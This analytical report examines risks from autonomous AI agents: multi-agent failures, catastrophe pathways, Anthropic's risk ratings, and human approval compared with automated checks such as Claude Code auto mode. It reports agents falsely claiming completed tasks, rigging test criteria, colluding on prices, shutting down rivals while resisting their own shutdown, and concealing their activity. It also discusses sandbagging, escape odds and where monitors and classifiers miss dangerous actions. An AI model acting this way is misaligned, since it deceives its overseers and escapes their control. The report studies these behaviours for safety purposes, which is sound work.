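In several of the cases Shapira and colleagues describe, agents reported that they had completed a task when they had not. One agent was supposed to protect a secret in an email but had no tool for deleting emails. It disabled its email program instead, without properly checking that the secret was gone. A person who received such a report might ask how the agent had deleted the email, but a second agent might record the secret as deleted and begin the next step.

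Caveats also get lost when agents pass work to one another. If each agent in a chain has a 90% chance of passing on a warning such as "this figure is an estimate", the warning has only a 59% chance of getting through five hand-offs.

Anthropic tested how well models cope with another agent that is unreliable. The model being tested had to make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four other agents, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the model could find the liar by comparing them, but Anthropic never warned it that any of the agents might be lying. As Anthropic raised that rate, Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

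More suspicion would not solve the problem by itself. The agents should have distrusted the liar, but in a second experiment they needed to trust a colleague who contradicted the majority. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, for example in hiring or property buying. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and the facts that favoured the right one were spread among individual members. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other models. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time.

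### Loops and fights over shared resources

Agents that react to one another can also create work indefinitely. If each message leads to an average of r further messages, and r is less than one, a single message results in a total of 1 / (1 − r) messages, including itself. That is two messages at r = 0.5 and ten at r = 0.9. If two agents are both instructed to answer every message, r equals one and the exchange continues until a resource runs out or something outside the exchange stops it. Shapira and colleagues found loops of this general kind, along with uncontrolled use of computing resources.

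The job queue in Anthropic's experiment had a similar problem. It made sense for each agent to send more requests because the others were sending so many, but together the agents overwhelmed the system, which a test with one agent would not have shown.

Agents can also interfere with each other when they share resources. In a second episode from the *Risk Report*, Anthropic gave several Mythos 5 agents mathematics problems and accidentally put them in one environment, where they shared files, tools and a limited allowance of calls to other software. ITHome reports that agents shut down others that were using the shared resources and tried to avoid being shut down themselves. Nobody had told them to compete, and the mathematics problems gave them no reason to do so except that they all needed the same resources.

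Anthropic studied such conflicts more systematically after seeing similar behaviour in real use. Three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. With every model Anthropic tested, the copies soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. Copies disabled each other's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly killed the others' work, and disguised their own code as someone else's.

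Each model was run 120 times, and the outcomes differed greatly between models. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or never reached a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, although some of these included a lockout that the agents later reversed. In many successful runs, the agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a person to step in.

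A truce between agents is better than sabotage, but it may not be what their users wanted. In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents held a contest for the fastest version of the program, and the losers then abandoned the programming language their users had asked for. In one case, the agent working in Rust looked for test criteria that would seem neutral but favour its own version. A manager who had given three conflicting instructions would probably want to know about the conflict before the agents resolved it.

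Agents can also collude. Anthropic had three to eight agents compete as sellers with identical costs, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents could talk over a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list. A company that reviewed only its own agent's prices might see nothing wrong.

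### When agents check one another

Having several agents check another agent's work can also reduce errors. If each checker misses 20% of errors and their mistakes are independent, two checkers together miss 4% and three miss 0.8%.

The benefit is much smaller if all the checkers miss some errors for the same reason. In the right-hand column below, a tenth of all errors come from a misunderstanding that all the checkers share. Each checker still misses 20% of errors overall, and their mistakes on the remaining errors are independent.

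| Number of checkers | Errors missed if checkers are independent | Errors missed if a tenth fool every checker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |

Two checkers are well worth having whether or not they share a blind spot. A third helps a lot if the checkers are independent, but if they share a blind spot it hardly helps, and adding more copies would never bring the miss rate below 10%.

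Agents working together showed promise in Anthropic's search for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum, asked them to review each other's findings and had a separate agent decide which were new and valid. With Mythos Preview, this group found 266 vulnerabilities, while agents working separately found 21. The group used about four times as much computing and could search more of the code. In the code that both methods searched, they found similar numbers of vulnerabilities for the same amount of work. But they had only 12 findings in common, so each found vulnerabilities that the other missed.

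The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of peer review, because Anthropic didn't run the same group without it. Checking a reported vulnerability is also easier than checking most office work, such as a decision about whether someone still counts as a customer, because an agent can often run the code and see whether the attack succeeds.

Anderson recommends that the model monitoring an agent come from a different model family, because copies of one model may make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that this will help only partly. Giving the monitor different information from the agent may matter just as much. In the former-customer example, a monitor with access to the billing records could detect that some customers on the deletion list are still paying.

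## What would turn such failures into a catastrophe

Most failures of unattended agents are small, and someone can repair them or live with them. A catastrophe, in the sense used here, is harm to very large numbers of people that they can't recover from for years, such as mass deaths or the lasting loss of a service that a whole country needs. For an agent's failure to become one, four conditions have to hold together:

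- **Reach:** the agent can affect systems on which very many people depend.
- **Speed:** the effects spread faster or wider than anyone can correct them.
- **Joint failure:** several safeguards fail at the same time.
- **Permanence:** nobody can undo the loss at acceptable cost.

Knight Capital's 45-minute failure met three of these conditions. The orders went out faster than staff could react, the warnings and the position limit both failed, and Knight could not get its money back. The failure lacked reach, because the loss fell mainly on the company's own shareholders.

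If each of the four conditions held independently in one serious incident out of ten, all four would hold in one out of 10,000. But the conditions can be linked, because an agent with access to a widely shared system can also spread its errors through that system, and one mistaken belief can defeat several safeguards. If one incident in ten involves such access, and each of the other three conditions holds in half of the incidents that meet the previous ones, all four hold in one incident out of 80. Neither number is an estimate of the real risk, but the difference between them shows how much the risk depends on whether the conditions tend to occur together, which nobody has measured.

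### Accident, misuse and misaligned aims

An accident, misuse or an agent's own misaligned goal can cause the same damage, but step-by-step review doesn't help equally against all three.

In an accident, nobody wants the harm and the agent has no reason to hide what it is doing, so a reviewer who understands the task can see the mistaken action and refuse it. When review fails, the reasons are ordinary, such as approval fatigue or the reviewer sharing the agent's wrong assumption.

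Step-by-step review may not stop deliberate misuse, because the person approving the agent's actions may be the one who wants the harm. The hackers who used Claude for espionage, for example, would have approved every step. Having to approve each action still slows an attacker down, and an unattended agent removes that limit. Review offers more protection when an outsider hijacks someone else's agent through prompt injection, because the reviewer is then the victim and has good reason to refuse.

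An agent with a misaligned aim pursues something that neither its user nor its developer wants. It may try to deceive an honest reviewer, as when Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless in the British tests. Some misaligned behaviour also includes no step that a reviewer would reject. For example, an agent might sandbag on safety research, deliberately doing it less well than it could. Each step would look acceptable, and only someone who knew what better work looked like would notice.

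### Which conditions hold today

The table applies the four conditions to four pathways that could lead to a catastrophe. The entries are judgements as of December 2026.

| Pathway | Reach | Speed | Joint failure | Permanence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion through shared software | Met | Met | Partly met | Mostly not met |
| Agents running infrastructure or markets | Mostly not met | Met | Not shown | Met for infrastructure, partly for markets |
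| Agents doing AI research | Met | Not yet met | Partly met | Not met unless a model escapes |
| Gradual reliance | Partly met | Not yet met | Partly met | Not yet met |

### Intrusion through shared software

Most programs contain components that other people wrote. In this pathway, an agent finds a flaw in a widely used component, or gets malicious code into one, and gains access to organisations that use it. The agent then uses credentials stored there to get into other systems. Defenders have to notice the intrusion and write a fix, and then every affected organisation has to install it.

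Software with this kind of reach has many flaws. Bengio and colleagues report that new AI models abruptly raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%. According to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), defenders using Claude found more than 33,000 critical and high-severity flaws in widely used software, including open-source code that much of the internet runs on. Defenders now have a chance to fix these before attackers exploit them. But a known flaw stays dangerous until people have installed the fix, and attackers can search with similar tools.

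Speed also favours the attacker. If the number of affected organisations started at one and doubled every six hours, it would reach 16 after a day and 256 after two days. Continued doubling would bring it to 268 million after a week, but the intrusion would run out of targets before then. Cline replaced its unauthorised release within hours, but people had already downloaded the unauthorised version thousands of times.

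It is harder to judge whether several safeguards would fail together. They did at Cline, but in the British tests a single volunteer stopped an attack on an open-source project by refusing to approve the code. Most of the damage isn't permanent, since organisations can rebuild computers from backups. But they can't take back stolen data, and patients may die if a hospital loses its systems for a week. A catastrophe would probably require the intrusion to destroy the backups too, or to damage physical equipment.

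In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report concluded that fully autonomous attacks remained limited because AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks. TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* lists observed failures such as issuing irrelevant commands, losing track of the state of the attack and failing to recover from simple errors. That conclusion is now out of date, because models from Anthropic and OpenAI broke into real organisations during tests in 2026, in Anthropic's case without human help. The earliest break-in that Anthropic found dates from January, before the report came out.

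### Agents running infrastructure or markets

In this pathway, several operators give agents built on the same model control of physical or financial systems, such as power grids or trading portfolios. Then a situation arises that nobody tested. The agents react similarly and make it worse, and staff have only minutes to work out what is happening.

Knight Capital's case shows how quickly losses can build up in markets, and a fault on a power grid can spread within seconds. An operator can sometimes cancel trades or compensate for them, but a blackout can kill people and destroy equipment that takes many months to replace.

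The missing condition for a catastrophe is control over systems that many people depend on. There is little public sign that general-purpose agents run power grids, water systems or payment networks without people approving their actions. This is only weak evidence that they don't, because operators might not publicise such use.

Joint failure is less likely here than with shared software, because some safeguards don't rely on anyone's judgement. A relay disconnects an overloaded power line whatever the agent intended, and an exchange can halt trading. These safeguards could still fail if an agent had permission to change their settings, or if many agents acted at once, each within its own limit. For example, if 50 agents each shift 100 megawatts of demand at the same time, the grid has to absorb a change of 5,000 megawatts, about the output of five large power stations.

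### Agents doing AI research

AI developers use their own agents to write training code, produce training data and run safety tests, so a fault can pass from one model to the next. If an agent writes a filter to remove harmful examples from the training data and the filter misses one kind, the next model learns from those examples. When that model helps to write the tests for its successor, it may well fail to test for the behaviour it has learned to treat as normal. An agent with a misaligned aim could do the same deliberately.

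Developers already rely heavily on this kind of work. Anthropic says Claude writes a "large majority" of the code merged into its production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company also uses Mythos 5 and the unreleased "Model 2" heavily for coding and data generation. Bengio and colleagues write that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations, so the people in charge may struggle to understand and verify that oversight.

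Faults have already reached models in training. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic admits that its checks did not find every flawed training environment before Mythos Preview trained on it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, commenting on Anthropic's August 2026 report (thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*), lists further episodes, including direct training on misaligned behaviour during a production run and a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources were not monitored. These were the company's own errors, but they show that a fault can get past the checks, whoever causes it.

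Evidence of deliberate sabotage by agents comes mainly from simulations. Besides the interference described earlier, Lynch and colleagues observed agents covertly changing code and mislabelling transcripts to influence what happened later. The mislabelling is particularly relevant because a developer might use such labels to train or test another model.

Training a new model still takes weeks or months, which leaves time for someone to find a fault. Anthropic says AI makes its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. A developer that still controls every copy of a faulty model can also withdraw or retrain it.

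Anthropic uses this to argue that it would stop most sabotage in time. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sets out the steps: a misaligned model would probably need many attempts, many of those would happen where Anthropic monitors, Anthropic would detect at least one, and it would then fix the problem. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of detection, the chance of detecting at least one in 50 attempts would be 99.5%. If the chance per attempt were 0.5%, it would be 22%. If all the attempts happened where nobody was monitoring, it would be zero.

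Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic failed to notice the break-ins during its cyber-security tests until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search old records. The objection is strong, because the models weren't even trying to hide.

The argument also applies only to reversible damage, so Anthropic treats irreversible threats separately. The main ones are a model copying itself to outside computers and a hidden copy running inside the company. Suppose each escape attempt has a 10% chance of being detected, a 1% chance of succeeding, and otherwise no effect. A model that keeps trying then has a one in eleven chance of escaping before anyone detects it. An operator might accept those odds for a corrupted file it can restore, but not for an escaped model it can't recover.

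### Gradual reliance

This pathway develops gradually, without a single failure to start it. An organisation gives a job to agents and has people check the results, but they check less over time because the results are usually good. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* mentions this tendency, known as automation bias, among the safety report's concerns. Experienced staff leave, and new employees never learn to do the work without AI. If the agents then turn out to have a serious fault, or the supplier withdraws them, the organisation has nobody who can take over the work.

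For example, suppose that each year a company loses 20% of its remaining staff who can do a job by hand, and doesn't replace them. About 33% remain after five years and 11% after ten. If the company needs 40% of them to keep going without agents, it loses that ability after about four years. The loss isn't visible at the time because the agents are still working.

Reach is growing, most clearly in software, but most organisations could probably still do their agents' work themselves, if more slowly. They could also train new people, so the loss of skills isn't permanent. This pathway is dangerous because it weakens the last safeguard in each of the other three, which is switching off a faulty agent. That safeguard is no use if people can't manage without the agent. Step-by-step review would help only if the reviewers could still do the work, because someone who has only ever approved an agent's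 decisions may not recognise a bad one.

### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report 2026 is the broadest assessment of these risks. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report concludes that no combination of current methods eliminates failures entirely, and that agents could make failures worse because people have less opportunity to intervene before harm occurs. "Having AIs that are more autonomous means less oversight," Bengio said in remarks quoted by MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*.

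Experts disagree much more about loss of control, where an AI system operates beyond anyone's control and regaining control is very costly or impossible. Some consider this implausible and others think it likely enough to worry about, according to ASIS's *2026 International Safety Report*. They agree that misaligned goals would make loss of control more likely. The February report can't settle the disagreement, and it predates nearly everything researchers learned from the incidents that came to light in the summer.

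### Anthropic's risk ratings

Anthropic has gone further and rated the overall risk from its own models. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) gave the first rating in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* and knew of no comparable document from another leading developer. Anthropic rated Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and issued more ratings as its models improved.

| Published | Main model | Rating |
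|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |

The June entry comes from the model's system card, the document that accompanies a release. Its summary first rated the risk "low", but Anthropic corrected this to "very low" on 25 June. Seven weeks later, the company raised the rating to "low". Axios reports that it cited the recent cyber-security incidents. According to Mowshowitz, the arguments in the August report alone would support "very low", but Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain of them. These explanations can both be true, because incidents that the company had failed to notice are a good reason to trust its earlier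 arguments less.

Anthropic's "low" rating covers only the risk that a model with wide access inside an organisation misbehaves in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. It excludes two of the three causes, mistakes and deliberate misuse, so an agent that shut down a power grid by accident would not count. Anthropic also gives no numbers for its ratings, so nobody can say how much riskier "low" is than "very low".

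Within that scope, Anthropic's April report says the harm would be very unlikely if models couldn't reliably do complex technical work and people were heavily involved in reviewing all of it. The risk would be higher if models routinely did significant technical work with very little oversight, as senior employees do. Mythos Preview was already closer to the higher-risk case. Anthropic used it extensively as an autonomous agent, including in settings without frequent human interaction, and acknowledged that it couldn't rely on limited access to rule out any of the pathways it had considered.

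The rating therefore depends on the models' behaviour and on monitoring. The LessWrong post identifies the most important claim as being that models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, which would let them misbehave without leaving evidence. If that claim is wrong, a lack of evidence is little reason to think that no misbehaviour occurred. The post also notes that Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts from the British tests when it published the August report. Those tests included the clearest case of concealment so far.

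METR's outside reviews support the general level of the ratings more than the reasoning behind them. METR endorsed the October 2025 rating but had doubts about some of the evidence. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February edition, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion of very low risk from automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August edition, METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

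The August misalignment rating has had a less thorough review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they call relatively lightweight.

Safeguards that exist on paper may also be missing in practice. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports an eleven-month gap that Anthropic disclosed in the August report. Bioweapon filters guard against misuse, which the misalignment rating doesn't cover, but Anthropic's case for that rating also depends on working safeguards.

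### Other developers

OpenAI's closest equivalent is a judgement about what one model could do. In August 2026, according to Axios, OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities. Anthropic's rating also takes into account what its models are inclined to do and whether anyone would stop them, so a model with dangerous capabilities can still get a low rating.

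METR compared developers more directly in a pilot assessment of agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), which summarizes the results, gives the central finding that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, in which agents run without the developer's knowledge or permission. This suggests that the risk Anthropic describes is not limited to Anthropic. Monitoring systems caught over 80% of attempts in artificial scenarios, which would be reassuring for actions someone can undo, but much less so for a model's escape.

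### Will firms and regulators keep agents away from high stakes?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the best-known reason to expect that AI agents will have limited reach until they are reliable enough to justify more. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that an AI system's abilities matter less than the power people give it. In their account, organisations adopt new technology slowly where mistakes are dangerous, and regulators demand evidence first. A company that deploys an unreliable system usually pays for its failures, so poorly controlled AI makes little business sense. People would also have to see a system perform reliably in less important tasks before they trusted it with more important ones.

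Some of what happened in 2026 fits this view. Bengio and colleagues found that uncertainty about agents' reliability and security had become a barrier to adoption. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected customers. The lack of public evidence that agents run critical infrastructure is also what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict.

In software, however, autonomy spread quickly. Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenClaw and its derivatives became the fastest-growing open-source projects in history. Anyone can install such an agent on a personal computer without asking a regulator or a security department. The stakes of each installation are low, but together the installations give agents access to many systems.

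The incentives are also weaker than the argument requires when the harm falls on someone else. Hugging Face didn't choose to run OpenAI's tests, and the Philadelphia police had no say in Anthropic's. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that regulation has to help where market incentives fall short, but it can do so only if regulators know what companies are running. Good performance in minor work also doesn't prove that an agent is safe in major work, because a small pilot will usually miss a rare fault and an agent may behave differently when it has more access.

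The argument is weakest inside the AI companies. Anthropic withheld Model 2 from the public but used it heavily for its own research, and it deployed Mythos Preview internally before any customer had it. A hospital or an electricity company can refuse an agent that it doesn't trust, and a regulator may require it to. When a developer uses its newest model to help develop the next one, the same company usually both gains from the extra speed and decides how much review is enough.

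## Human approval and automated checks compared

The obvious safeguard for an agent is to have a person approve each action before it happens. Claude Code worked that way by default until August 2026, when Anthropic began starting new sessions in auto mode, in which a second model checks the agent's actions instead. Auto mode is now the default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic justified the change with evidence that most people barely read what they approve. That evidence is good, but it doesn't show that an automated check can replace a person who does read the requests.

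### Why approval weakens as requests multiply

The first problem with human approval is the time it takes. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. At one minute per action, a person would need 167 hours, or about four working weeks, to review them all. Most of these actions stayed inside a sandbox and needed no approval, but reviewing the other 720 would still take 12 hours.

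A reviewer who gets too many requests can only skim, so sending them more can reduce the number of dangerous ones they catch. Suppose a reviewer gets 500 requests a day, five of them dangerous, and has time to read 100 carefully. If they catch 90% of the dangerous requests they read carefully and 10% of those they skim, they will catch 1.3 of the five on average. If a filter passed on only 100 requests, including four of the dangerous ones, the reviewer could read them all carefully and would catch 3.6 on average.

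Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, found the same pattern in a simulation where the reviewer began to tire after 25 requests. When the reviewer saw everything, 57% of dangerous actions got through, compared with 42% when the reviewer saw only the riskiest 64%. Turan assumed the fatigue rather than measuring it, so real reviewers may tire differently.

Psychologists knew that people are bad at watching for rare events long before there were AI agents. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals and found that people watching a dial for rare movements missed more of them after the first half hour. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for target objects missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

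A related problem is automation bias, or trusting a machine instead of checking it. In a simple flight simulation in the 1990s, Linda Skitka and colleagues gave some people a warning system that was usually right. When the system failed to flag an event, these people missed it more often than people who had no warning system. Someone who approves an agent's actions faces both problems, because dangerous requests are rare and a usually competent machine proposes each one.

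Habit makes this worse, though its effect is hard to measure. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many click without reading, but most requests are harmless, so a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. Stronger evidence is that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and that 62% of users have at some point switched them off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. A product therefore shouldn't treat past approvals as permission for later actions.

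Even an attentive reviewer may not be able to judge a request from its text. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, describe a standard command that clears a project's temporary files and rebuilds the program. The command's effect depends on a separate file that the reviewer doesn't see, so it can delete only files that the build can recreate in one project but delete the source code and its history in another. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that weak user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do.

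### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, though nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode.

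The testers blocked 143 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89.0%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed. The other numbers in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

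If every command had needed approval from both a tester and auto mode, the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. That is 76 percentage points more than the testers stopped alone, but only 0.6 points more than auto mode stopped alone. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, compared with about 16 if their misses had been independent of auto mode's.

The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Fatigue only partly explains why testers approved dangerous commands, because they approved about 83% of them even early in a session.

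The gap between 14% and 89% is too large to be due to chance in the sample, but there are good reasons not to apply it to everyone. Anthropic commissioned the study and sells the product that did well in it. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a database had been deleted. Every command was clearly dangerous from its text, and that kind of danger should be the easiest for an automated check to catch. The comparison also leaves out harmless commands that the testers or the automated check would have refused by mistake.

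People have done better in other tests. In a browser game described in scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, players caught about two-thirds of the threats, presumably because the goal was to look for them. Several of the game's prompts turned out to be ambiguous because their risk depended on how a programmer's computer was set up.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people who didn't work in software as they supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who reviewed every action blocked about 60% of these seven. A second group reviewed only ten actions selected by a model, including all seven, and was no stricter, blocking 54%.

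Over a third of the actions in Yan's study deserved a refusal, compared with one prompt per session in Anthropic's, so based on the older research we would expect a higher catch rate in Yan's. Some approvals also reflected what people wanted. In the first group, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, an unrequested action that few people would mind. Without that action, the group's approval rate for overreach falls from 40% to 32%.

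A third group could avoid repeated decisions by setting rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. But they chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules and approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Overall, they blocked about 40% of overreaching actions, the worst result of the three groups.

### How an automated check works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that lets the agent read files without a check. The agent can also edit files inside the project unchecked, because programmers can review and reverse those edits later. Before most other actions, such as shell commands and requests to outside services, a separate model called a classifier decides whether the agent may proceed.

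The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for a bad action, and removes the results of tool calls because they could contain a prompt injection. Without those results, if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that name or made it up.

It then compares the action with more than twenty kinds of action it should block, such as destroying data, weakening security or changing shared systems. It also checks whether any of a few exceptions applies and whether the user authorised the action. A request to "clean up old branches", for example, doesn't authorise deleting branches on a shared server, since the user may have meant only the local copies.

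The classifier works in two stages to save time. The first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is instructed to block when in doubt. Only the actions it flags go to the second stage, where the model reasons before deciding.

When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to step in, or the run ends if the agent can't ask anyone. The agent can therefore usually recover from a wrong block with one retry and continue working.

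OpenAI's Auto-review is similar but examines only actions that would leave the sandbox. In the snapshot of 10,000 actions, it approved 713 of the 720 requests and refused seven. The agent found another way in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. A person who gets three questions instead of 720 has time to read them. The danger is now mainly in the 713 requests that Auto-review approved without a person reading them.

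### What automated checks miss

Miss rates vary enormously from test to test.

| Check and test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| Auto mode, 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Auto-review, synthetic cases of an overeager agent | 9.7% |
| Auto mode, the 1,053 planted commands | 11.0% |
| Auto mode, 52 real cases of an overeager agent | 17% |
| Auto mode, deliberately ambiguous requests | 81% |

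The 52 real cases came from Anthropic staff, who had either refused the action or found it afterwards. Anthropic calls the resulting 17% "the honest number", but with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. It also concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action.

Some of these misses result from reducing false alarms. On the same 52 cases, the first stage alone missed 6.6%, but it also flagged 8.5% of harmless actions in ordinary traffic. The second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. If 100 of 100,000 actions were dangerous, the first stage alone would block 93 of them along with about 8,500 harmless actions, while the two stages together would block 83 dangerous actions and about 400 harmless ones.

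OpenAI accepted a similar trade-off in its automated code reviewer, reasoning that people bypass a slow or noisy system. That makes sense for everyday programming, but an operator whose agent can do something irreversible might well prefer the first stage's settings for that one kind of action.

The 81% comes from Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, the first independent test of auto mode. They wrote 128 requests for four routine jobs, such as deleting old branches or restarting a service. Each request had a clear purpose but left open exactly which things the agent could touch or how much was at risk. According to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, 142 of the agent's 253 actions went beyond what the user had authorised, and auto mode blocked 27 of those 142.

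Part of the gap between 17% and 81% arises because 36.8% of the actions were file edits that the classifier never examines. But it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions it did examine, so most of the gap has another cause. People had noticed all 52 of Anthropic's cases, whereas Ji and colleagues deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets next to each other.

Anthropic's analysis of its classifier's misses points to the same weakness. In most of those it studied, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. The ambiguous requests almost exclusively test how well the classifier judges whether the user has agreed. Ji and colleagues therefore don't regard their result as contradicting Anthropic's, and 81% isn't an estimate of what auto mode misses in normal use.

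The classifier blocked 27 of the 91 unauthorised actions it examined (30%) and 22 of the 69 authorised ones (32%). It couldn't tell the two apart on these requests because it lacked information about what the user meant, and a stricter setting would only have blocked more of both. The test dates from early April, before Anthropic gave the classifier more context. Another Claude model labelled the actions, and people verified the labels. The test had no human comparison group, though a user who wrote an ambiguous request would at least know what they meant by it.

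Wu and colleagues examined a different gap, where the check lacks information about what a command will do. In their tasks, a user asks an agent to run a tool that also destroys a file. With auto mode, 62.7% of these tasks ended in harm. When they replaced its classifier with one that first ran each command in an isolated copy and received a report of the effects, harm fell to 6.9%.

Making the check more suspicious was a poor substitute for this information. A more suspicious version without the report blocked 61.8% of identical but harmless commands, while the version with the report blocked 1.0%. Wu and colleagues designed both the method and these tasks. They also ran auto mode with other companies' models, so the figures don't describe Anthropic's product as sold. On another group's benchmark, the improvement was much smaller, from 14.8% to 10.0%.

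### Evidence from real use

Anthropic also compared real sessions with manual approval and in auto mode, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how clearly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, on the level of deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions.

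Users chose their own mode, so the comparison isn't randomised. Those who approve by hand may be working on riskier systems, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, including ten with serious harm. If 160 manual sessions and 420 auto mode sessions were flagged, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe. Auto mode sessions might attract more flags because they tend to run longer. The figures are consistent with the tester experiment but add little to its evidence.

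The British company Apollo Research ran a more controlled test by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real programming sessions. After Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to strengthen the classifier, Apollo retested it on others that Anthropic had never seen. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

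If the original miss rate on the unseen attacks was also 12%, the changes removed about 6 percentage points of misses but added nearly 2, which cancelled roughly a third of the improvement. An operator who adjusts a check should therefore repeat the old tests as well as run new ones.

The three dangerous actions that auto mode blocked inside Anthropic show that the check can prevent serious mistakes. In each case, Claude then found a safer way or asked the user. Three successes alone don't establish a catch rate, though, and an alert employee might have refused the same requests.

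### Where people still add value

Claude Code users reject only 3% of individual permission requests, but they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work. A plan is easier to judge because it is usually in ordinary language and describes the whole task. Users also have only one plan to review, and rejecting it wastes little work because Claude hasn't started the task. In the former-customer example, a manager reviewing the plan could have objected to the agent's definition.

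The 39% figure shows that people read plans and respond to them. It is unclear whether they do the same for single requests. The figure doesn't measure how often users catch dangerous plans, since many probably reject a plan because they prefer another approach or have changed their minds. Plans may also be wrong more often than single commands.

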